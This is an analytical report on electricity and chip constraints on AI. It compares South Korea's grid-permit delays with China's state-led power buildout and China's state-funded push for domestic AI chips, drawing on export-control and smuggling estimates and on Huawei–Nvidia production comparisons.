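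Hanam is a prominent example of a common problem. Seo (2026), in *Power Plants Are Built, but the Grid Is Congested*, reports that KEPCO finishes only 18.3 percent of its grid projects on time and that 283 are delayed. Lines and substations of 345 kilovolts or more take about ten years on average to complete. Lee Su-jeong (2026), in *Power Lines Blocked by Complaints and Permits*, attributes this largely to residents' complaints and permits.

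Geography makes the conflict worse because the capital region generates only 64.8 percent of the electricity it uses, and the rest has to come from other regions on lines that cross other people's land. Villagers along the route worry about their health and property values, while the power goes to Seoul. South Koreans have elected their mayors since 1995, so mayors have good reason to listen to these complaints, and they can refuse or delay local permits. Residents of Miryang, in the southeast, fought a KEPCO line for years until police cleared their protest camps in 2014. A law passed that year increased compensation for people near large lines, but many still consider it too little.

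More generous payments would have to come from KEPCO, a utility with weak finances. The government controls electricity prices and kept them below the company's costs when fuel became expensive in 2021 and 2022. By the end of 2024, KEPCO had liabilities of more than 200 trillion won. It now plans to invest over 72 trillion won in the grid, which means borrowing more or charging customers more. Delay could also be expensive. Seo reports fears that the trouble at Hanam could cost 300 billion won a year.

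### The AI programme in late 2026

The current government has revived some of the old methods. In December 2025 it launched a fund to invest 150 trillion won over five years in AI, chips and other strategic industries, with half of the money coming from state-backed bonds. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 of its chips, about 50,000 for public projects and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. The chips would need more than half a gigawatt of power at the Abilene site's rate of just over two kilowatts each. In September 2026 Prime Minister Han Seong-sook said that the success of the government's "megaprojects" depended on getting electricity in time, according to The Korea Herald's *Timely power supply key to success of megaprojects, PM says* (2026).

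*Korea unveils plan to power AI boom entirely with clean energy* (Jung, 2026) describes the climate ministry's "electrostate" strategy, which would meet AI's electricity demand from clean sources. Those sources will also need transmission lines to reach their customers. A special grid law in force since September 2025 allows the government to speed up approvals for important lines and pay more compensation. Seoul Shinmun reported that ministers were considering using it to push the Hanam project through before the residents agreed.

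Parliament also passed a special act for AI data centres, which takes effect on 10 March 2027. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *Local Permit Bill Four Months Before AI Data Centre Act*, explains that developers will be able to apply to the science ministry for all their permits at once. The act also creates special zones and, outside the capital region, eases the assessment in which officials check whether the grid can serve a large new customer. Telecompaper's *Korea tightens power grid rules for Seoul data centres, eases regional development* reports that the government is making the same assessment stricter around Seoul. Moving data centres closer to power plants would reduce the need for long transmission lines, if developers are willing to go there.

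The exemption could encourage speculation. Data centres account for 93 percent of the volume in applications for grid assessments (Choi Ho, *Stop Squatting on AI Data Centre Sites*, 2026), and the draft rules had no provision against developers who obtain a permit and build nothing. Such projects could occupy the best sites and grid connections while others wait.

Local consent has also become an issue again before the act takes effect. Ten lawmakers, including Chae Hyun-il of the ruling Democratic Party, have proposed a bill requiring large AI data centres to get a new permit from a mayor or governor, who would have to consult residents first. Chae's office cites the Yeongdeungpo district of Seoul, which has four data centres and expects nine more, some of them next to schools. The bill leaves the size threshold to a later decree, so it is unclear whether those sites would need the permit.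 Companies fear that the bill would cancel out much of the time saved by the single application.

Some of the technical rules are also unfinished. An AI data centre's power use can change by megawatts within a millisecond, which can disturb the grid. The government promised connection and operating standards by the end of 2026 (Lee Jun-hee, 2026, *AI Data Centre Power Swings Every 0.001 Seconds*). On 4 December the industry was still asking for them, along with tax credits as generous as those for chip factories (Hong, 2026, *Raise AI Data Centre Tax Credits to Chip Level*).

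The standards may matter more than the tax credits. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model of a 100-megawatt American data centre, a year's delay costs about $550 million over the project's life, while losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. A data centre in South Korea starts about 16 months later than one in the United States. If the figures are similar in South Korea, a tax credit would have to be very large to offset that delay.

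### Capacity differs by sector

South Korea's record is hard to describe with a single measure of state capacity, because being good at helping exporters doesn't give officials the means to settle disputes over substations. Towns compete for chip factories, which each occupy one site and bring jobs and tax revenue, but a power line needs the cooperation of many towns and gives most of them little in return. Chip makers also sell abroad at market prices and can pay for much of their own expansion, while KEPCO depends on electricity prices that politicians are reluctant to raise.

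Democratisation, which began in 1987, affected these tasks unequally. The state could no longer impose a route on villagers or make savers pay for industrial loans. By then the chaebol needed less direction, which fits Evans's argument that successful developmental states strengthen groups that later escape their control. Democracy alone cannot explain the slow grid, since data centres start much sooner in the United States. The difference also depends on who pays for a project, who benefits from it and how early the two sides can agree.

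South Korea's chip industry is strong, but problems on the grid could still hold it back. Samsung and SK hynix are building a large group of chip factories in Yongin, south of Seoul, and Seoul Shinmun warns that blocking the East Coast line could disrupt the factories' power supply. A dispute over one converter station could therefore reduce the supply of memory for AI data centres in other countries.

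## China's electricity buildout and its data centres

In 2025 China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity, according to Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Since 2021 it has added more capacity than the United States has in its entire history. Like South Korea, China has state-controlled grid companies and a government that favours chosen industries, but Chinese officials can settle a power line's route without years of talks with every town along it. Most of the new power goes to factories, homes and vehicles. AI companies also benefit from the system, though China would have built it without them.

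### From a five-year plan to a power line

Every five years China's leaders issue an overall plan for the economy, and government agencies then write more detailed plans for particular sectors. Patel and Liu (2026) describe this sequence in *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' for renewables mean for climate change?* The overall plan for 2026–2030 came out in March 2026, and by early August plans for energy, renewables and the power system had come out too. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, issued these three sector plans with the National Energy Administration, which it supervises.

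The *15th Five-Year Plan for the New Power System* (2026) separates "expected" targets from "binding" ones. The target of increasing total capacity from 3,890 gigawatts in 2025 to 5,400 in 2030 is only expected, so it mainly shows companies how much building the government anticipates. A target for ensuring adequate electricity supply is binding. Provincial energy departments carry out the plan locally, and power companies build the projects.

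The central government approves nuclear plants and the main lines between provinces, while provincial governments approve most coal, wind and solar plants within national limits. Planners also prepare projects well before demand arrives. The power plan lists four new links between regional grids to approve and start building, three to hold in reserve and several more to study. Officials are responsible for securing the land, forest and sea areas the projects need. A grid company that knows about a line years ahead can survey the route and find suppliers early.

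Most of the companies building China's electricity system are state-owned. Two of them, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run nearly all the network. China Energy, a state-owned generator, supplied more than an eighth of national demand at a peak in July 2026, according to Lu's *National Power Load Breaks Record Twice Since July* (2026). These companies borrow largely from state-owned banks, which charge them low rates because they expect the government to back the debt. Officials expect investment of more than 20 trillion yuan (about $3 trillion) in major energy projects between 2026 and 2030, and more than 5 trillion yuan in the new grid, according to China Policy's *blueprint for new energy system with over C¥20 tn in investment* (2026).

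David Fishman, an electricity consultant in Shanghai, thinks state finance explains much of the difference between China's electricity buildout and that of the United States. He says in Roytburg's *AI experts return from China stunned* (2025) that the Chinese state funds strategic sectors before demand appears and accepts that some projects will fail. Private American investors usually want a return within three to five years, but a power project can take a decade to build and pay off.

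China's best sites for wind and solar power are in the north and west, far from the big coastal cities. Ultra-high-voltage lines carry the power between them. For a given amount of power, doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts the energy a line loses as heat to a quarter. China had 46 of these lines in July 2026 and could send more than 340 gigawatts from west to east, according to Liu Yuanyuan's *National Power Load Sets Three Records This Summer* (2026). The target for 2030 is over 420 gigawatts. During a heatwave in August, Beijing ran its air conditioners on solar power from Qinghai at midday and wind power from Heilongjiang in the evening, according to CCTV News's *National Power Load Hits New High* (2026). Shanghai generated only 52.2 percent of the electricity it used in 2025 and bought the rest from elsewhere, according to the city's economy and informatisation commission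 (2026).

Competition between provinces speeds up the buildout. All 31 provincial governments included new energy industries in their plans for 2026–2030, according to Huanqiu's *New Energy Becomes the Biggest Consensus in Local Industrial Plans* (2026). A provincial leader gains jobs, tax revenue and growth from a wind farm or battery factory, and has little reason to check whether the neighbouring province is building the same thing. Provinces also tend to protect their own power companies, and the national power plan calls for regular campaigns against local governments that interfere improperly in electricity markets.

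Recent shortages gave officials another reason to build too much rather than too little. Between 2020 and 2022 several regions had the country's first large-scale blackouts in over a decade, according to Xu and Wong's *The AI boom needs electricity, but Western grids are strained*. In 2021 coal became so expensive that many power plants lost money at regulated electricity prices and cut their output. In 2022 a drought left Sichuan's hydroelectric dams short of water. *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (Murtaugh, 2025) dates the present construction spree from the 2021 and 2022 shortages. The latest plan's principle is "power first", which Wang (2026) interprets as building moderately ahead of demand.

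### What the capacity figures mean

China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, including 315 of solar and 119 of wind, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). It generated 10,600 terawatt-hours of electricity that year. Yew and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, put this at about a third of the world's electricity and 2.4 times the American total.

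Xinhua reported in *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) that wind and solar accounted for 47.3 percent of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 percent of the year's output. Allowing for plants that had only just opened, a gigawatt of Chinese wind or solar power produces roughly 1.4 terawatt-hours a year. The 434 gigawatts added in 2025 should generate about 600 terawatt-hours annually, the same as about 70 gigawatts of plants running continuously. That is more than the increase in demand expected in 2026, when officials forecast that China's electricity use will grow by about 500 terawatt-hours.

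China's official plan implies about 1,500 gigawatts of additional capacity in the five years to 2030, or 300 a year, while the research firm BloombergNEF projects more than 3,400 gigawatts, or 680 a year. China can exceed the official figure, as it has with earlier targets. It reached its 2030 goal of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar six years early. An analyst quoted in Benchmark's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan for New Energy System Development* calls the new targets a "policy floor". Different counting rules may also explain part of the gap. Chinese officials report solar capacity after conversion to alternating current, whereas forecasters often use the panels' own rating, which is higher.

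Building in 2026 has so far been closer to the plan than to the forecast. Capacity reached 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October, up 270 gigawatts from the end of 2025, according to National Business Daily's *Installed Capacity Reaches 4.16 Billion Kilowatts* (2026). Developers often hurry to finish projects before the new year, and they added about 140 gigawatts in the last two months of 2025. A similar rush would bring the capacity added in 2026 to about 410 gigawatts. One likely reason for the slowdown is that new wind and solar projects must now sell their electricity at market prices. Huanqiu reports that fierce bidding has pushed those prices down sharply in some provinces.

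### How much power is spare

A reserve margin is the amount by which available supply exceeds the highest demand. Fishman told Roytburg that China's has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent, compared with about 15 percent on a typical American regional grid. If "never" includes 2021 and 2022, when parts of China lost power, then some of that margin must have been electricity that people could not use.

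China's electricity demand reached a record 1,557 gigawatts on 7 August 2026, according to Xinhuanet's *National Power Load Hits Fourth Record This Summer* (2026). How much spare capacity China has above that peak depends mostly on how one counts wind and solar. The government's 2030 targets for firm, or dependable, capacity are low: at least 11 percent of wind capacity and 6 percent of solar capacity, with help from batteries at the plants.

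| Supply counted (capacity at the end of June 2026) | Gigawatts | Margin over the August peak |
|---|---|---|
| All plants at full nameplate capacity | 4,040 | 159% |
| All plants except wind and solar | about 2,040 | 31% |
| The same, plus 6 to 11 percent of wind and solar capacity | 2,160–2,260 | 39–45% |

Even 39 percent is too high, because some coal plants are always under repair and dams produce less in a dry year. Surplus power in the north-west is also of little help to the coast when the transmission lines are full. The power plan's binding target is a supply adequacy ratio above 1.1 by 2030, up from below 1.1 in 2025. The plan does not define this ratio, but if it is dependable supply divided by peak demand, as the name suggests, China's margin in 2025 was under 10 percent. American planners normally count only a fraction of wind and solar capacity in their margins, so Fishman's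 comparison probably mixes two methods.

Officials' warnings are consistent with a modest margin of supply over demand. In July 2026 the energy administration expected the country as a whole to have enough power, but warned that some regions could run short in hot, windless weather or after sunset. Several eastern, central and southern provinces were already tight at peak times and relied on power transferred from elsewhere, while the north-west had a surplus.

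The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecasts that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, three times what it expects all the world's data centres to need. If peak demand rises to 1,800 gigawatts by then, China's minimum adequacy ratio of 1.1 would leave 180 gigawatts above the peak, some of which operators would have to keep for breakdowns. Goldman's forecast looks high because it would require a ratio of more than 1.2, though China may well exceed its minimum. But even 180 gigawatts is six times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. The bank could therefore still be right that electricity is unlikely to hold back Chinese AI nationally, even if spare capacity is only half what it forecasts.

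### Power for AI and power for everything else

China's data centres of all kinds used 166 terawatt-hours in 2024, twice as much as in 2019, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). That was less than 2 percent of the country's electricity. BloombergNEF expects them to account for 6 percent of the growth in Chinese demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 38 percent in the United States.

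Industry and transport account for much more of the growth in China's electricity demand than data centres do. Factories are replacing coal and oil with electricity, and the power plan includes enough chargers for 110 million electric vehicles by 2030. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* cites a forecast from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that data centres will use 479 terawatt-hours in 2030. To reach that level, their consumption would have to grow by about 50 terawatt-hours a year, a tenth of the current annual growth in national demand.

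In *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, Ma cites an estimate from the bank Macquarie that the power Chinese AI will need through 2030 equals 1 to 5 percent of what the country added in the previous five years, compared with 50 to 70 percent in the United States. Factories, homes and vehicles already use most of the rest of China's added power, so AI companies there can join a grid that other customers largely pay for. If AI demand turns out twice as high as expected, the national system would have to grow only slightly faster. Fishman told Bloomberg that connecting a new data centre to the Chinese grid is "a non-issue". In the United States, where total demand was flat for about twenty years, AI companies often have to wait for new supply or build their own.

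### Moving data centres to the power

In 2022 the government launched the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which steers data centres towards the regions with the most land and renewable energy. The reasoning is that moving data through optical fibre costs less than moving electricity across the country. The programme designated eight national computing hubs, which contain ten data centre clusters. New data centres in the main hubs are supposed to get at least 80 percent of their electricity from green sources.

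One of the clusters is in Zhongwei, a city on the edge of the desert in Ningxia. In May 2026 a China Mobile data centre there began to receive electricity directly from a 500-megawatt solar farm. A 1.5-gigawatt wind farm nearby was due to join the grid in September and supply power at night. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that together they will be able to meet the cluster's demand of 2.29 terawatt-hours a year. That is an average of about 260 megawatts, and the two farms' combined capacity is nearly eight times as large. A data centre can meet the 80 percent rule over a whole year and still depend on coal power on a windless night.

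Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is closer to Beijing and growing faster. *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (Yan, 2026) reports that companies were building 22 computing projects in one of its industrial zones, with nearly 30,000 construction workers. Companies with sites there include Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Electricity costs as little as 0.35 yuan (5.2 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and outdoor air can cool the servers for almost ten months a year. *Wind and Solar in Western China Light the Future of AI* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in June 2026 and immediately began spending it in a small Inner Mongolian city.

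These reports come from state media, which have an interest in presenting the programme as a success. But electricity use is a more reliable sign of activity than the number of buildings, and Ulanqab's computing industry expects to use about 9 terawatt-hours in 2026, up from 4.3 in 2025. That is an average load of roughly one gigawatt for all the city's data centres combined. Local officials are planning an industrial park where the government would build wind and solar plants and share the power among the data centres. They think the surrounding area has room for another 10 gigawatts of wind and solar, which could generate over 30 terawatt-hours a year.

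National policy increasingly supports such projects. Logan notes in *China Energy Brief* that the *15th Five-Year Plan for the New Energy System* (2026) is the first national energy plan to mention computing power. The plan encourages computing centres to connect directly to wind and solar farms. Farms that supply data centres this way are the clearest case of power built for AI, but they are still a very small part of what China is building.

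### Discounts for domestic chips

Cheap power is also a way to support Chinese chip makers. A November 2025 analysis by Weijin Research, reproduced in Ma's article, found that subsidies had cut the electricity price for data centres using domestic chips to below 0.4 yuan (about 5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour in the national hubs. American industrial customers paid 9.1 cents on average.

The subsidy only partly offsets the Chinese chips' lower energy efficiency. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system did about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 but used 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much energy for each operation. At the subsidised price of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 9.1 cents in the United States, the electricity for each operation still cost about 40 percent more in China. The Chinese price would have to fall to about 0.28 yuan (4 cents) per kilowatt-hour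 for the costs to be equal.

The comparison leaves out the price of the chips and the extra cooling that inefficient chips need, and both companies have since announced newer systems. A company that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips because of American export controls may accept a higher electricity bill. The discount then works much like directed credit with a condition attached. Abundant power makes this policy affordable, but it doesn't increase the number of chips.

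### Idle computing centres and wasted power

Reuters reported in July 2025 that some of the new data centres were using as little as 20 percent of their capacity. Connections between the western hubs and the cities had proved too slow for AI tasks that need an immediate response. Distance matters less for training a model, but many of the centres lacked the advanced chips for it. Provincial rivalry probably contributed too, because a local government can take credit for opening a data centre whether or not customers arrive.

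Ulanqab has avoided some of these problems because a signal from its data centres reaches Beijing in under five milliseconds, and the large internet companies that use them bring their own users. The programme therefore seems to work better where a company with a known need chooses the site than where local officials build first and look for tenants afterwards.

China also wastes a growing amount of wind and solar power through curtailment, which means that plants produce less than they could because the grid cannot take the electricity or nobody nearby needs it. The national curtailment rate for solar rose from 3.9 to 6.6 percent between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, and in Tibet it reached 34 percent. The government has raised the rate it will tolerate from 5 to 10 percent. Logan reports that the official curtailment rate for renewable energy is just under this limit and that analysts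 believe the true rate is substantially higher.

A 10 percent curtailment rate on China's 2025 wind and solar output would waste about 250 terawatt-hours a year, 1.5 times what all its data centres used in 2024. Data centres could absorb some of this, and Fishman thinks officials welcome them as a way to "soak up oversupply". But much of the waste occurs around midday in remote places, while data centres need power at all hours. Curtailment statistics may also become less informative, because under the power plan they will exclude projects that supply nearby users, including wind and solar farms with direct lines to data centres.

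Coal fills many of the gaps in China's renewable supply. Fossil fuels generated almost 58 percent of the country's electricity in 2025. Even the large "clean energy bases" in the northern deserts depend on coal plants to keep their long-distance lines supplied. Patel and Liu cite an estimate from the research group Global Energy Monitor that coal provides 42 percent of the power these bases send to the rest of the country. If AI demand outgrows new renewable supply, Fishman expects China to run idle coal plants harder, which he considers undesirable but feasible. This spare capacity is an advantage for the speed of AI development, but using it would harm the climate.

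Overbuilding also makes debts harder to repay. In the first ten months of 2026 the average Chinese power plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output, 214 hours (8 percent) fewer than a year earlier, which left it less income to pay its lenders. Falling market prices make this worse for new wind and solar farms. State banks can extend the loans, but that weakens the pressure on companies to stop building. The government also pays coal plants to be available when they are not running, and passes the cost on to electricity users. Reuters expects more of the price wars and poor returns that followed China's booms in solar panels and electric vehicles. An AI company that connects to an overbuilt grid still gets its power quickly, while banks, taxpayers and other customers cover most of the cost of the idle plants.

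## China's state-funded drive for AI chips

China has spent heavily on chips since 2014, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. The state uses many of the same methods for chips as for electricity, including state shareholdings, cheap loans and orders to buy from favoured suppliers, but they work more slowly for chips. A province that wants another solar farm can buy panels, cables and transformers from Chinese factories that already make them in bulk, and a delay at one farm doesn't stop the others. An AI chip needs a processor, stacked memory and a package that joins them, so a shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips. Some of the machines that make these parts come from only a few companies outside China, and those companies' governments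 restrict what they may sell to China.

State funding is also a poor substitute for manufacturing experience. A factory's yield, the share of its chips that work, rises as engineers process thousands of wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) and trace the causes of defects. Japan's chip makers also had to gain this experience in the 1970s, but they could buy American equipment. China has to develop substitutes for some foreign equipment while it learns to make the chips.

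### Money, tax relief and orders to buy

The main state investor is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. Together, these sums equal about 3 percent of what officials expect China to invest in major energy projects between 2026 and 2030. However, the fund usually buys only part of a project, so total spending on chips is much larger.

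A chip factory can cost billions of dollars before it sells anything, and a company that borrows to build one owes interest whether or not the chips work. The Big Fund buys shares instead of lending, so it can wait for a return. For example, it was one of five minority shareholders in a Beijing subsidiary of SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker. *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) reports that SMIC bought out all five with new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion). SMIC now keeps all of the subsidiary's profits, and the fund holds shares in a listed company and can eventually sell them.

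The six largest state-owned banks provided about a third of the fund's 2024 round, and state banks also lend directly to chip makers. The insurer China Life also plans to provide nearly all the money for a 5-billion-yuan chip fund, according to *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (Li, 2026). Chip companies have started their own fund with 3.91 billion yuan, according to *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026).

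Since 2020, China has offered companies that make chips at 28 nanometres or finer an exemption from corporate income tax for up to ten years. Smaller numbers mean newer processes, and 28 nanometres was the most advanced around 2011. The exemption does little for new factories because they have no profits to tax.

In late 2025 the government reportedly told data centres that receive state money to use Chinese AI chips. It also told chip makers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. The equipment order ensures that Chinese toolmakers have customers who use their machines every day and report faults. But a factory with less reliable tools will probably make fewer good chips for some years, so the state has to weigh having more AI chips now against having a more independent industry later.

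Progress has been much slower than officials planned. China aimed to make 40 percent of the chips it uses by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026). Industry estimates of the actual share in 2020 were around 16 percent.

### Empty factories and corruption

The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC), which local officials backed from 2017 although its founders had no record in chip making. The company announced plans to invest 128 billion yuan and hired a former senior executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads contract chip making. It bought a lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML, then used it as collateral for a bank loan. The money ran out, the local government took over, and in 2021 the company dismissed its staff without having sold a chip. The American company GlobalFoundries also abandoned a factory it had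 planned with the Chengdu city government.

Rivalry between local governments helped cause these failures. It also contributes to overbuilding in the power system, but a surplus wind farm can still generate electricity, while a half-built chip factory produces nothing.

In 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, general manager of the national Big Fund, and of several people at the company that managed the fund's money. They also investigated Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group that had borrowed heavily for acquisitions and defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2025 a court convicted Zhao of corruption and gave him a suspended death sentence.

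South Korean officials in the 1970s could judge a subsidised firm by its exports. Officials in Wuhan had no comparable test, because a chip factory takes years to produce anything and few outsiders can assess its progress. Not all the money was wasted, though. Unigroup's subsidiary YMTC became a serious maker of storage chips, and its experience in bonding layers of silicon could now help Huawei. The state also let HSMC close, as Juhász and colleagues recommend for failing firms.

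### Huawei as organiser

Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips and depends on SMIC to make most of the processors. It used TSMC until American sanctions ended that arrangement in 2020. Since then it has built up a group of domestic suppliers, which SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes as a vertically integrated network of tools, factories and design. Huawei backs the equipment maker SiCarrier, whose affiliate Yuliangsheng was testing a lithography machine in 2025. It has also sent engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to adapt their software to its chips, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

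Huawei therefore does some of the work that Japan's trade ministry did for the VLSI project. It probably has better information than a ministry, because it uses what its suppliers make and quickly finds out what doesn't work. But it competes with other designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba, for the same scarce parts. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75 percent of the high-bandwidth memory made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028. A ministry could in principle send that memory to whoever would use it best, while Huawei has an interest in keeping it.

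### The production chain in late 2026

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells and which export controls keep out of China, so Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can print even finer patterns by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, but this is slow and adds chances for error.

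In July 2026 a state-owned company, Aishengna, began mass production of China's first domestic immersion lithography machines. It had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, another Shanghai lithography company, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna has delivered the first five and that factories are testing them for 28-nanometre chips. Analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that can reliably process thousands of wafers. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it is years from production. ASML still made about 16 percent of its sales in China in the first half of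 2026.

Chinese chipmaker SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030, because both companies are improving and SMIC has no EUV machines. SMIC's yields are also lower. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC.

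Manufacturing defects lower the yield of AI chips more than that of phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall randomly on a wafer with density D, the yield, or share of processors without defects, is about e^(−DA) for processors of area A. In an example from Epoch AI, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 35 percent for a processor of 400 square millimetres and 18 percent for one of 665. Huawei's main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contained two processors of roughly 665 square millimetres each. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two of roughly 400, so Huawei gave up some speed per chip to get more working chips.

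High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest constraint on China's AI chip production in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, mostly from Samsung, before American controls on it took effect at the turn of 2025, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT started 2026 with capacity for only 5,000 HBM wafers a month. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects this to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. China's HBM is about two generations behind the best Korean and American products.

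China is stronger in packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished chip. Foreign companies have sent this work to China for decades, and American export controls don't cover many of the tools it requires. Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the gain has to come from larger processors or more of them in each package. Huawei also intends to stack processors on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It will start with phone chips, because they are small and run cool, and the first stacked Ascend is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser processors in 2028.

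Software is the last step, and poor software can waste much of what the earlier steps achieve. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, dates from 2007, and developers know it well. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer and harder to use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But software problems may be the easiest for state pressure to solve. If Chinese companies cannot get Nvidia chips, they have to use Huawei's, and their complaints help Huawei fix CANN. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the delivery company Meituan reports training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. This suggests that large training runs on domestic chips are now possible.

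### Export controls, imports and smuggling

American export controls cover finished AI chips, the equipment for making them and the memory inside them. TSMC is also not allowed to make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, though Huawei got around this in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company.

The rules on finished chips have changed repeatedly. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the October 2022 rules banned chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed. The United States banned those a year later. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of its best chip of the time but plenty of memory bandwidth. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington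 required a licence in April 2025. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the much faster H200.

ChinaTalk tried to count all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
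| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the computing power that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, gave almost the same figure. This agreement lends the total some support, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork. For example, ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The count also leaves out H200s, because the orders were still unconfirmed.

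Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median estimate for smuggling of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records offer some support for large flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

A change in American export policy could add more to China's AI computing power than several years of Chinese investment. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. That makes chip exports valuable for Washington to offer or withhold in negotiations.

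### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 chip production by calculating how much memory the company could get from each source and how many chips that memory could supply.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
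| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total is 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and it matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. Only 16 percent would contain Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

Epoch AI then converted the chips into H100-equivalents. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's expected 5.9 million equal about 23 million. This puts Huawei's share at just under 4 percent, or at most 6 percent within the range of error Epoch AI considers plausible. The conversion is based on the chips' rated arithmetic speed, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider.

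Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's individual chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to a chip that Nvidia released in late 2024. Huawei compares better when price is taken into account. If an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model produces text, so Huawei's chips are probably more competitive for running models than for training them.

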